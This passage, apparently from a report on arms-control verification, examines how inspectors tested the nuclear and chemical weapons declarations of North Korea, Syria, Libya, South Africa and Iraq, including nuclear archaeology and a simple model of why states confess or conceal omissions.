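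The americium in the plutonium also indicated its age. Reprocessing removes the americium that forms as plutonium-241 decays, so any americium found later has formed since the last separation. About 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 decays into americium in the first year, and about 14 per cent in three years. Plutonium from a single campaign should all be the same age, but the samples indicated at least three campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

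These measurements showed that the declaration was wrong, but not by how much. Inspectors can identify the isotopes in a batch of plutonium from a drop of waste, but they can estimate the size of the batch only if they know how much waste it produced. The agency had reason to believe that two places North Korea had not declared as nuclear sites held more waste. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix used the special inspection procedure to request access to both sites and to further information, according to the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993).

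North Korea offered to keep discussing the inconsistencies but refused access to the sites. The agency's board passed a resolution on 25 February calling on it to comply. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board repeated its call in a second resolution on 18 March, and on 1 April it found North Korea in non-compliance and reported the case to the Security Council.

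North Korea said the reactor still contained its first load of fuel. If only damaged rods had been removed, there was almost no other plutonium to declare. It also accused the agency of partiality. When agency officials visited Pyongyang in September 1993, the North Koreans said the special inspection request had bypassed the normal procedure for clearing up inconsistencies and relied on "false information from the third country". They demanded an apology, the withdrawal of the board's resolutions and action against the staff responsible. The agency replied that it had been impartial. It had already offered to protect any military secrets at the two sites.

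The complaint about foreign information had some basis, because American satellite images had drawn attention to the sites. But the agency found that the isotopes in the product and the waste didn't match by analysing samples from North Korea's own plant, and that mismatch would have existed even if the images had been misleading.

The fuel in the reactor offered another way to check North Korea's account. Rods that had been there since 1986 would have absorbed more neutrons than rods loaded in 1989. The exposure also depends on a rod's position in the core, so inspectors needed to know where each rod they measured had been. In May 1994 North Korea hurriedly unloaded the fuel in a way that made it impossible to know this. The board concluded in June that it could no longer find out whether North Korea had diverted material from the reactor in earlier years.

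That October, an agreement with the United States froze the main plants at Yongbyon, and inspectors stayed there to monitor the freeze, but the agreement postponed the question of the first declaration. The IAEA and North Korea held 17 rounds of technical talks without progress on the main issues. In 2000 the agency estimated that a full check of the declaration would take three to four years, but North Korea wouldn't discuss a programme of work, and in December 2002 it ordered the inspectors out. The IAEA has never established how much plutonium North Korea had separated by 1992, whether it had replaced the reactor's first core, or what was at the two sites.

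### Nuclear archaeology

Nuclear archaeology, which the physicist Steve Fetter named in 1993, means estimating past production from physical traces in reactors and enrichment plants. It can work even when records have disappeared or fuel rods have been moved, because the structure of a reactor usually stays in place. The best-developed method uses the graphite in reactors like the one at Yongbyon.

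Graphite slows the neutrons in such a reactor. Some of those neutrons turn uranium-238 in the fuel into plutonium, while others strike impurities in the graphite and change their isotopes. The fuel comes and goes, but the graphite stays, so it accumulates the effects of every load. The method has five steps:

1. Inspectors drill small samples of graphite from many places in the core and record each position.
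2. A laboratory measures the isotopes of an impurity, such as boron or titanium, in each sample.
3. Analysts compare the result with unirradiated material to calculate how many neutrons passed through that place over the reactor's life.
4. A computer model of the reactor converts this exposure into the amount of plutonium made in the fuel nearby.
5. The analysts fit these local values to the whole core, add them up, and compare the total with the declaration.

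Boron shows how the third step works. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons readily and boron-11 hardly does, so the ratio of the first to the second falls as the exposure rises. If R₀ is the original ratio, R the measured one, and s the cross-section, which expresses how readily boron-10 absorbs slow neutrons, the exposure is

Φ = ln(R₀/R) / s

With s at about 3.8 × 10⁻²¹ square centimetres, a ratio that has fallen to a quarter of its original value implies about 3.6 × 10²⁰ neutrons per square centimetre. The same exposure would turn roughly one in a thousand uranium-238 atoms into plutonium, or about 1 kg for every tonne of uranium in the core. This simple calculation leaves out faster neutrons, the plutonium that the reactor consumes, and the difference between the graphite's exposure and the fuel's, so the computer model has to correct for all three.

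Boron works only for a lightly used reactor. At five times the exposure of such a reactor, about one boron-10 atom in a thousand is left, too few for a reliable measurement. Titanium isotopes change much more slowly, so they suit reactors that have run for decades.

Researchers from PNNL, an American government laboratory, tested the method on a retired British power reactor at Trawsfynydd in Wales. Their results suggested that the method can estimate a reactor's lifetime plutonium production to within a few per cent. That precision is more useful for small programmes than for large ones. A 3 per cent error on the 103.4 tonnes from America's production reactors would be 3.1 tonnes, more than the inventory difference, so the method couldn't show whether a few bombs' worth was missing. For a reactor that had made 30 kg, the same percentage error would be less than 1 kg.

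The method would therefore have suited North Korea in 1994. Graphite samples would have given the total plutonium the reactor had ever made, and measurements of the fuel would have shown how much it still contained. The difference would have been the plutonium in fuel removed earlier, regardless of what was in the operating records. The reactor has run again since then, so samples taken now would also reflect later production, and inspectors would have to separate the two periods by other means.

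Even a perfect estimate from the graphite would give only the amount of plutonium made, not whether operators separated it from the fuel or where it went afterwards. Inspectors also need access to the core before anyone dismantles it. For reactors that use heavy water instead of graphite, they would have to use a different permanent component, such as a metal support, and a model suited to it.

An enrichment plant's depleted uranium, called tails, is evidence of how much enriched uranium it has produced. Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235. If a plant enriches it to 93 per cent and the tails contain 0.3 per cent, each tonne of product leaves about 225 tonnes of tails. If the tails contain 0.25 per cent, each tonne leaves about 200 tonnes. An inspector who measured the stock of tails correctly but misjudged their average uranium-235 content by this 0.05 percentage points would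 therefore misestimate the amount of product by about 12 per cent. Making fuel for power stations also produces tails, so the inspector has to work out which product each batch belongs to.

Operators may also feed enriched uranium back into a plant. American plants produced 859.2 tonnes of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, but operators put 114.2 tonnes back in for further processing or dilution. Anyone who added up each plant's output without knowing this would count some of the material twice.

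Plutonium and uranium accounts can be checked against each other, because reactors consume uranium to make plutonium. The Savannah River reactors used up 51 tonnes of uranium-235 while making plutonium, tritium and other isotopes. If a state understated its plutonium production, it would also have to falsify its uranium consumption or the accounts would conflict. An outside comparison of the two American accounts found them reasonably consistent.

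## How a wrong declaration is corrected

Inspectors can show that a declaration is wrong, but only the declaring state can amend it. North Korea refused even to let inspectors see its suspected waste sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a fuller procedure for getting a state to correct its figures, and Syria has tested that procedure more than any other country has.

### The steps under the Chemical Weapons Convention

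Three OPCW bodies take part. The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff, including the inspectors. The Executive Council consists of 41 member states and meets several times a year. The Conference of the States Parties includes all 193 members and normally meets once a year.

| Step | Who can start it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The Secretariat or any member state | The declaring state has to explain a discrepancy |
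| Consultation | The Secretariat or any member state | Officials meet, exchange documents and may agree to interviews and sampling |
| Amendment | The declaring state only | The state formally changes its declaration |
| Inspection of what is added | The Secretariat | Inspectors compare the new entries with what is on site |
| Referral | The Secretariat or a member state, to the Council; the Council, to the Conference | The political bodies can set deadlines, suspend rights and inform the United Nations |

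Most queries come from inspectors whose count differs from the declared number. A government can also question another government, which has ten days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the government that asked can ask the Council to obtain a better one, and if its doubts persist for 60 days, it can ask for a special session of the Conference.

Only the declaring state can amend its declaration, even when inspectors have found the missing item. In November 2025 the OPCW's director-general reminded Council members that the convention separates the declaring state's role from the Secretariat's, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). This matters in practice because a state that lists a weapon accepts that it owns the weapon and has to destroy it. If inspectors could write the entry, the state could dispute it and refuse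 to pay for the destruction.

New entries then go through the same process as the original ones. Inspectors visit the site and check the contents against the amendment. The Council approves a plan for verifying the destruction and a facility agreement, which sets out how inspectors will work at the site.

If consultation fails, the Secretariat must report its unresolved doubts to the Council. The Council can ask the state to correct the problem by a deadline. If the state misses the deadline, the Conference can suspend some of the state's rights, and either body can take a grave case to the United Nations. The Secretariat cannot punish anyone. It also cannot open an investigation by itself when a state is suspected of using chemical weapons, as the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) notes.

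A member state can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council's members vote against it within 12 hours. No government demanded one in Syria during the eleven years that Bashar al-Assad's government and the OPCW argued over the country's declaration.

### Syria's declaration under Assad

Syria joined the convention on 14 September 2013, during a civil war and under the threat of American air strikes. Three weeks earlier, there had been a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria submitted its full declaration on 23 October, listing about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and their ingredients. Documents on the OPCW's website showed that Syria had disclosed 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader chemical weapons talks* (2025).

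In the first stage, ships carried the declared chemicals out of Syria in 2014, and other countries destroyed them all. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. Al-Bab reports that people on social media took this to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left, although the OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria had declared.

In April 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to deal with the gaps its staff had noticed. The team consulted Syrian officials repeatedly, interviewed people who had worked in the programme, took samples and asked for documents. Syria began to amend its declaration, adding several research sites and a plant that had made ricin, a poison extracted from castor beans. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) counted 17 amendments by September 2021 and attributed them to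 the investigators' discoveries. There were 20 by the time Assad fell.

In December 2024, days after Assad's fall, the OPCW's director-general divided the remaining concerns into two groups. According to the OPCW (2024), the first group involved significant amounts of chemical weapons that Syria might never have declared. The second involved weapons that Syria had declared but whose fate the Secretariat could not verify. The first group concerns the completeness of Syria's declaration, and the second concerns its correctness.

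Much of the second group came from claims of earlier destruction. Syria said it had disposed of all its ricin before it joined the convention, and that it had used up about 2,000 aerial bombs designed for chemical agents or converted them into ordinary ones. Either claim could have been true, but such claims are hard to check because, like discards in a plutonium account, they take an item off the books and leave inspectors nothing to count. A state that had destroyed 2,000 bombs would ideally have orders, transport records and scrap to show for it. During a war it might have none of these, just like a state that had hidden the bombs.

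Chemical traces raised doubts of the first kind. Samples from a military research site that Syria had not declared contained traces of the nerve agents sarin and VX. Syria had declared another site as a production facility it had never used, but the team concluded from samples and other evidence that nerve agents had been produced or loaded into weapons there. As with North Korea's plutonium, the samples contradicted Syria's account but did not show how much agent it had made.

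By the end, the team had raised 26 issues and resolved seven. The other 19 involved, in the OPCW's words, "large quantities of potentially undeclared and/or unverified chemical warfare agents and chemical munitions".

Syria also became less cooperative as the questions accumulated. For about two years from early 2021, it blocked a full round of consultations by refusing a visa to one of the team's experts. In July 2021, it told the OPCW that Israeli missiles had struck al-Nasiriyah 1, an underground site it had declared as a former production facility. One of the open issues concerned this site. Al-Bab reported that the OPCW wrote three letters about it in the following weeks. Even a genuine air strike can help a government hide something by destroying evidence that inspectors might have used.

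### Why the political step came so late

The Council first set Syria a deadline backed by a penalty in July 2020, more than six years after the team began work. It was responding to an attack, not to the gaps in the declaration. As Abdulghany recounts in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds in April 2020 to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on Ltamenah, a town in western Syria, in March 2017. Syria was supposed to have given up its chemical weapons by then, so the attacks implied that the declaration was incomplete.

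The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities where it had made and stored the weapons used in the attacks, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the outstanding issues with its first declaration. Syria did none of these. In April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW votes suspend Syria's rights*. AP (2026) reports that no member had received such a penalty before.

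The penalty was mild. Syria could no longer vote, stand for election to the Council or hold office in the OPCW's political bodies. It stayed a member, could still attend meetings, and kept all its duties. The decision brought no new information, and the 19 issues were still open when Assad fled to Moscow in December 2024.

Russia blames the Secretariat for this. Its ambassador to the United Nations, Vasily Nebenzya, said in September 2026 that the staff had dragged the process out for more than a decade, according to The National's *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials* (2026). He also accused them of looking for "so-called concealed elements" of the programme so that they could blame the former government. By the time he spoke, inspectors had found some of the concealed elements, and Syria had declared them. Even so, a permanent inquiry can become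 a means of political pressure, and a state that really had lost its records would have found it very hard to satisfy the team.

### What the new government declared

Syria's legal obligations stayed the same after the change of government, because the state is the party to the convention, but inspectors gained more access. The director-general visited Damascus in February 2025, and OPCW teams began visiting sites the next month. In October the OPCW re-established a continuous presence in the country. Former weapons scientists agreed to interviews, and their accounts supported the Secretariat's view that the old government had not declared its whole programme, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026).

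Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW Secretariat had information that more than 100 others might have been involved in the country's chemical weapons program. By late May 2026, the Secretariat had visited more than 20 locations and thought that at least four of them might belong in the declaration. In January, the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* had put the number at two or more.

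The work was slow despite the Syrian government's cooperation. Landmines and unexploded bombs covered the roads to some sites, and by May 2025 such explosives had killed or injured more than 900 people in Syria since Assad's fall, according to figures quoted by the OPCW (2025). The OPCW pulled its staff out in March 2026 because of fighting in the region and resumed visits the following month. Inspectors found one chemical warfare agent when they sampled buried barrels in August 2025 and a second when they took more samples the following January. Near Aleppo, the government was willing to show inspectors a site where somebody had reported 75 undeclared cylinders to the Secretariat, but it was evidently unable to guard the site. The cylinders disappeared before anyone could account for them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

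Paper records have been easier to secure. Syrian officials handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents in January 2026 and three more, containing over 7,500 pages, in March. The foreign minister said the total had passed 100,000 documents by October, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. He also said the old government had hidden or destroyed some of its records.

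The largest find came in May 2026, when an OPCW team visited undeclared locations near the northern coast and in central Syria. It found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands more pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta in 2013, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that Syria's representative to the OPCW put the number of bombs and rockets at more than 70.

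This time the procedure worked as its drafters intended. Inspectors had found the weapons but couldn't add them to the declaration, so Syria added them on 15 June. The United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting in September, lists the additions: one production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty chemical munitions, and two storage facilities where Syria had put the newly found items. In July the Council approved agreements for the two storage facilities, at Al-Qutayfah and Homs, and a plan to verify the destruction of the empty munitions. In August inspectors confirmed that the stocks matched the amended declaration and watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs.

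The bombs were unfilled, which puts them in the convention's Category 3, for empty munitions and equipment designed for chemical weapons. Destroying them removed much less danger than destroying 42 bombs full of sarin would have. Still, this was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons from Syria. The bombs were destroyed about two months after Syria declared them.

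### Rights restored before the work was finished

Under the 2021 decision, Syria would get its rights back only when it had completed all three measures demanded in 2020. The OPCW reported in May 2026 that Syria had not completed any of them, and 19 of the 26 issues were still open on 29 June. Yet on 9 July the Council restored all the suspended rights by consensus, on a proposal sponsored by 67 states.

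The Conference had made the restoration possible in November 2025 by letting the Council take progress into account and decide for itself. It also stated that the decision responded to Syria's particular circumstances and set no precedent. The Council did not find that the declaration was complete. Defence24 describes the restoration as political recognition of progress, not a certificate that disarmament is complete, and Abdulghany, a Syrian human rights campaigner, reads it the same way.

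There were 19 open issues when Assad fell and still 19 some eighteen months later, so the seven resolved issues were all resolved while he was in power. This seems odd, given how much more the new government had shown the inspectors. One reason may be that the Secretariat is no longer working mainly through the old list. It has begun to reassess the whole programme and inventory every site, munition and piece of equipment. Better access also raises new questions. For example, nobody had asked Assad's officials about the buried barrels.

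On 24 November 2026 the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference that earlier that month a team had found more suspected equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Ibrahim (2026) reports the speech for Syria's state news agency in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*. Dallafior said the aim was to return the handling of Syria's case to normal, and that the Secretariat was planning this with the government. Syria's delegation asked for a joint timetable for finishing the inspections and the destruction, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

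A lack of money may now delay the work more than a lack of access does. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that the OPCW lacked a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. Dallafior told staff that operations, including deployments to Syria, would pause in December while the organisation revised its plans for 2027.

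### Libya's hidden shells

Muammar Gaddafi announced in December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, that he would give up his unconventional weapons. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention early in 2004. Its first declaration listed about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, a larger quantity of ingredients for other agents, and more than 3,000 empty bombs. Libya crushed the bombs with bulldozers within weeks, but started destroying the mustard agent only in 2010. About half of it was left when the work stopped in February 2011, after equipment broke down and the uprising against Gaddafi began.

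In November 2011, weeks after Gaddafi's death, Libya's new authorities told the OPCW that they had found chemical weapons missing from the country's declaration. These were several hundred artillery shells and a few bombs filled with mustard agent, plus a little more agent in containers. Inspectors visited in January 2012 and confirmed that the shells were chemical munitions and therefore had to be declared. Libya amended its declaration and finished destroying the munitions about two years later.

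Gaddafi's omission was small by weight compared with what he had declared. It was more serious militarily, because an army can fire a filled shell at once, while mustard agent in a storage tank must first be loaded into a munition. All the bombs Libya had declared in 2004 were empty. Perhaps Gaddafi's officers kept a usable reserve on purpose, or perhaps the officials who compiled the list were never told about one depot's stock. The second explanation is harder to believe here than for Albania's forgotten canisters, because Libya's munitions were filled and only a couple of decades old.

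### Does correction need a new government?

In both countries, the hidden munitions became known only after the ruler was no longer in power. This evidence is not enough to conclude that governments don't correct their own false declarations.

Assad's government amended its declaration 20 times. The amendments were real corrections, and without them the OPCW would not have had the ricin plant on its list. But they mostly followed the inspectors' discoveries, and none disclosed anything that would have revealed a usable stock. Other states have corrected their declarations without a change of regime. South Korea did so after its uranium experiments, Albania after finding its canisters, and the United States and Russia through their joint commissions.

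These governments had little to lose from a correction. South Korea could blame its scientists, and Albania could blame its former dictator. The new leaders of Syria and Libya were in an even better position, because the omission discredited the people they had overthrown. Syria's foreign minister spoke in October 2026 of correcting "the declaration we inherited". Assad, however, couldblame no predecessor but his father. The first of the three measures demanded in 2020 would also have required him to name the places where his own forces had prepared a sarin attack.

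Syria and Libya are also a biased sample, because a revolution opens depots and archives, which makes omissions much more likely to become known where the government has fallen. The sample leaves out governments that hid weapons and survived, and governments that quietly destroyed what they had not declared. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of how often surviving governments hide weapons or correct their declarations. Still, about eleven years of consultations with Syria and seven years of membership for Libya were not enough to get their rulers to declare filled or usable munitions they wanted to keep, if that is why Libya's shells were missing.

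A new government may also lack knowledge of the old programme, because the people who ran it may be dead, abroad or under arrest. Syria, for example, has detained 18 suspects, some of them senior officers. A new minister may want to make a complete declaration but not know where all the depots are.

### The price of confessing

Suppose a state has submitted its declaration and then finds that something is missing from it, or has known this all along. It can submit an amendment and accept the consequences, or say nothing and hope that nobody notices. Let C be the penalty for confessing, P the penalty for being caught, and p the chance of discovery. A state that cares only about these costs will confess if

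C < p × P

The penalties include anything the state would rather avoid, such as sanctions, extra inspections, embarrassment, or the loss of a vote. Suppose the penalty for being caught is 10 units and the chance of discovery is 30 per cent. The expected penalty for staying silent is then 3 units. If the penalty for confessing is 4, the state stays silent. If the other parties reduce it to 2, the state submits the amendment.

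With a confession penalty of 4, getting the same result by other means would require inspectors to raise the chance of discovery above 40 per cent, or the parties to raise the penalty for being caught above 13.3. Both are often harder than forgiving a confession. The chance of discovery depends on access, intelligence and luck, while a heavy penalty depends on many governments agreeing to impose it years later. Syria lost its right to vote seven and a half years after its first declaration, and 49 states either opposed the decision or abstained. A government looking at that record would not have expected a very heavy penalty for the omission alone.

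The formula also explains why Assad's government corrected its declaration piece by piece. Once inspectors had a laboratory result from a building, the chance of discovery there was close to 100 per cent, and admitting to it was less damaging than denying it. The chance was still low for a depot that nobody had asked about. Each amendment could also make the next discovery more likely, since inspectors could interview a newly declared laboratory's staff and trace its suppliers. A state with several omissions therefore has a reason to keep silent about the small ones to protect the large ones.

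So far we have assumed that the hidden item has no value to its owner. If keeping it is worth B, the state confesses only if C + B < p × P. With a confession penalty of 2 and an expected penalty of 3 for silence, a state that values its hidden shells at 0.5 will still declare them, but one that values them at 2 will not. Leniency is therefore most useful for honest mistakes and unwanted leftovers, and does little to persuade a government that wants to use the weapons. Confessing can also have consequences that the verifier can't control. The OPCW could have promised Assad full voting rights, but it couldn't have protected him or his officers from prosecution for the sarin attacks.

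### The case against leniency and for a deadline

If a state can correct its declaration at any time with little penalty, it has less reason to get the first one right. Suppose that a government gains 1 unit by leaving out a depot, that inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding signs of it, and that the government loses only 2 units if it amends the declaration after they ask. It can then omit the depot and admit to it only if asked. Its expected loss is 30 per cent of 2, or 0.6, which is less than the 1 unit it gains. The same calculation applies to a careless government, if the 1 unit is the money it saves by not searching its old depots properly.

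The lenient penalty should therefore apply only for a short, fixed period after the first declaration, and only to items that inspectors haven't yet asked about. Outside those limits, the full penalty of 10 applies. Under this rule, the government that omits the depot faces an expected penalty of 3 for a gain of 1, so it does better to declare the depot at the start. An honest government that makes a mistake still has time to look again and correct it with a penalty of 2. The deadline also gives officials a reason to search early, because an omission they find later will carry a higher penalty.

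The CFE Treaty allowed 90 days for corrections, and this period brought some Soviet concessions. A much shorter period would punish states for slow record-keeping. Syria had to compile its chemical declaration within weeks while fighting a civil war, and Iraq had 15 days in 1991. Under such conditions, even a government that meant to be truthful would leave things out.

A fixed period for corrections can penalize a state for an honest discovery made years later. Albania found its canisters more than five years after its declaration was due, and under a strict rule it would have faced the full penalty for reporting them. The convention's 180-day rule for old chemical weapons avoids this problem because the period starts on the day a state finds them. But the state itself reports the discovery date, so the rule would be easy to abuse if it covered modern, usable weapons. One answer is to let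 a late confession qualify for leniency if the state can show how it made the discovery and lets inspectors question the people involved. The verifier would still have to decide whether to grant leniency, so the state couldn't be sure of the outcome before confessing.

The OPCW's treatment of Syria in 2026 was a late leniency of this sort. Syria regained its rights with most of the issues still open, which in the objectors' view shows other governments that they can get good terms without finishing the work. The Conference tried to limit this effect by declaring that the decision set no precedent. The circumstances limit it further, since the easier terms went to the successors of an overthrown government and so offer little encouragement to a government that expects to stay in power.

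## Deciding when a declaration can be accepted

The OPCW restored Syria's vote while 19 questions about its declaration were still open. Other verifiers also have to make decisions while questions remain, because a large weapons programme nearly always leaves some that nobody can answer. In South Africa, the IAEA accepted the government's account of its nuclear material in less than two years, although some records were missing. In Iraq, inspectors were still asking questions after twelve years, even though the government's main claim, that it had no banned weapons left, had been essentially true for years.

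### South Africa's uranium

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. Its safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September, and the country sent the IAEA its initial report on 30 October. The report included a large stock of highly enriched uranium that the agency had never inspected. South Africa kept the amount secret, but *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright 2015) estimates it at somewhat more than 800 kg.

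The report did not mention that nearly half of this uranium had been inside bombs. South Africa had built six bombs and made the uranium core for a seventh, then melted the metal down. The last of it reached the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state body that ran the enrichment plants, ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect. Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who took part in the inspections in both South Africa and Iraq, points out in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the agreement didn't oblige South Africa to say where the uranium came from or what it was for. The report could therefore be complete without mentioning the bombs, as long as it listed all the uranium.

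The IAEA's member states asked the agency to check whether South Africa's declaration was complete, and Hans Blix appointed a team of senior inspectors. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the agency had carried out 22 inspection missions by September 1993, including more than 150 site inspections. In September 1992 the team reported no evidence that any site or material was missing from the declaration. But the uranium-235 accounts didn't balance at either of the country's two enrichment plants. The team concentrated on the smaller pilot plant, which had made all the highly enriched uranium, and left the larger one, designed for reactor fuel, until later.

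If the pilot plant's known output contained less uranium-235 than the plant had received, the difference could be a hidden stock of bomb material or an error in measuring the tails (the depleted uranium left over).

One inspector recalls in the PNNL conversations that the plant's operators had broken the rules by keeping 15 years of operating records, which was lucky for the agency. The team examined many thousands of them and took away several thousand copies. South Africa also let it remove a few original pages. The FBI and agencies from other countries tested the age of these pages, and the results matched the dates on them. The inspector who worked through the records said he had never doubted them, because he came to recognise individual operators' habits and didn't think anyone could fake those. His team recalculated the 15 years of production with hand calculators.

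The daily detail mattered because the plant had run so irregularly. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, reports that it produced highly enriched uranium for only 115 of about 181 months. The rest of the time, workers were still building the plant, waiting for the enrichment to rise through its many stages, making reactor fuel, or repairing the plant after an accident in August 1979. Anyone who assumed steady production would have overestimated its output by more than half and might have suspected a hidden stock. Technical reports from the plant also described chemical losses peculiar to its mixture of gases, which reduced the output further.

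From the records, the IAEA could compare the uranium-235 that went into the plant with what came out, and the declared stock with what the plant could have produced. In September 1993 it reported that it had substantially reduced the gap between uranium-235 input and output, and that the product and tails were "consistent with the uranium feed". It also found the amount the plant could have produced "consistent with the amounts declared in the initial report". It had not yet explained the gap at the larger plant.

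### The bombs, and the records nobody kept

On 24 March 1993, while two members of the team were visiting the Atomic Energy Corporation, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. One inspector remembers being relieved, because the declared stock of highly enriched uranium was far too large for the country's one research reactor that used it, and the agency would otherwise have had to raise the matter itself.

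A week earlier, De Klerk had ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents, and they finished the day before the speech, so the inspectors had to work with what was left. They compared the records of Armscor, the state arms company that had made most of the bombs, with those of the Atomic Energy Corporation, and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had come back. South Africa had also kept some numbered parts and a log book for each bomb. Inspectors spent about four days in a vault checking the parts against the log books, and the numbers matched.

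Neither organisation had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the weapons programme, because officials considered it ordinary metal with little nuclear significance or financial value. Nobody had recorded the dismantling of the first bomb or the experimental devices either. The IAEA could say only that it saw no indication that substantial amounts of uranium were missing. The gap in the uranium records was tolerable because natural uranium must be enriched before it can be used in a bomb like South Africa's, and the pilot plant had shut down in 1990.

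South Africa partly made up for its missing records by inviting the inspectors to any place connected with the programme, and to other places case by case. According to Kelley, it granted every request. It had ruled out in advance any questions about foreign suppliers or about the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the bombs. When inspectors unexpectedly found traces of highly enriched uranium at a firing site, they were able to identify the source as a workshop that had handled both highly enriched uranium and another kind. Mayhew and colleagues credit much of the agency's ability to reconstruct the programme to this access.

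### How firm was the finding?

The strongest technical doubt concerns the tails. Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reports that the operators had measured the enriched uranium precisely but had never accurately weighed or analysed the tails. These filled some 600 cylinders, usually in five or six layers of differing composition. On average they contained 0.456 per cent uranium-235, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. South Africa estimated their weight at 370,643 kg, so the standard deviation in their uranium-235 was

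370,643 × 0.00071 ≈ 263 kg

Two standard deviations come to 526 kg, or 21 significant quantities. (Cochran's summary gives 256 kg, but the figures in the paper lead to 526 kg.) The Atomic Energy Corporation also published the 526 kg figure and added that the actual gap was less than a fifth of it. Cochran inferred that South Africa had declared about 88 to 105 kg less uranium-235 than the balance implied.

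A gap of 100 kg is well inside the measurement error, so it isn't statistically significant. But South Africa could have hidden 100 kg, or four significant quantities, and still passed the same test. The IAEA's report gave no figure for the gap before or after the team reduced it, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the balance had improved. On these numbers, the balance alone was weak evidence that the declaration was complete, and accepting it depended mainly on the operating records.

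Two outside estimates of South Africa's total production agree closely. Cochran's is equivalent to about 660 kg of uranium-235, and Albright's later estimate of 990 kg of uranium at an average enrichment of 68 per cent is equivalent to about 670 kg. But both estimates relied on information from South Africa, so both could be wrong if that information was false.

The accepted figure also turned out to be slightly low. Inspectors and South African staff spent years measuring small amounts of uranium in thousands of waste drums, and Albright reports that this added a little to the declared stock. Kelley dates the end of this work to 2012. In 2010, 17 years after accepting South Africa's account of its weapons programme, the IAEA first drew its broader conclusion that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

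Nobody can now repeat the whole investigation. Inspectors and South African officials trucked the remaining weapons records into the desert and burned them to keep the bomb design from spreading. In the late 1990s, according to Kelley, the agency lost its own files on the daily work, and when some turned up in 2008, someone shredded them.

Even so, accepting the declaration was reasonable. To hide a bomb's worth of uranium, South Africa would have had to forge years of operating records in many people's handwriting, on paper of the right age. It also had little to gain from hiding it, because the agreement let it keep hundreds of kilograms of weapons-usable uranium under inspection.

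### Iraq's false declarations

Iraq's first nuclear declaration, in April 1991, was a few paragraphs long and described only what the IAEA was already inspecting. Within weeks, inspectors found plants and tonnes of nuclear material that Iraq had not declared. Iraq also declared only some of its chemical weapons and missiles, and denied having a biological weapons programme.

In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed much of what it had not declared. The Security Council had ordered it to destroy its weapons under international supervision, but no inspector saw this work, and Iraq kept few records of it. Iraq admitted the destruction in March 1992. It then had to prove that it had destroyed weapons it had concealed, in quantities nobody else had counted.

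Over the following years Iraq submitted a series of declarations, calling each its "full, final and complete" disclosure. They were often wrong. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that many contradicted themselves or other sources, which let inspectors press Iraqi officials until their answers came closer to the truth. The nuclear declaration grew to hundreds of pages, and inspectors eventually judged it largely complete.

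In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but not that it had put them into weapons. The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq blamed Kamel for the earlier concealment, handed over a large batch of documents and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Kamel told UN interviewers that Iraq had destroyed all its weapons on his orders. His defection therefore produced evidence both that Iraq had lied for four years and that the weapons were gone, but the evidence of lying had a much greater effect on other governments.

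The inspectors had unintentionally destroyed evidence too. Kelley, a deputy leader of the IAEA's team for Iraq, recalls that UN officials expected the inspections to last as little as 90 days. Fearing that their mandate would end, the inspectors blew up buildings and broke up equipment before they had studied them properly. When they later asked about these items, Iraq often replied that the inspectors ought to know what they had destroyed.

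### How a true statement came to look like a lie

Inspections stopped in December 1998 and resumed in November 2002, after the Security Council demanded a new declaration. On 7 December Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages, in which it maintained that it had no banned weapons left.

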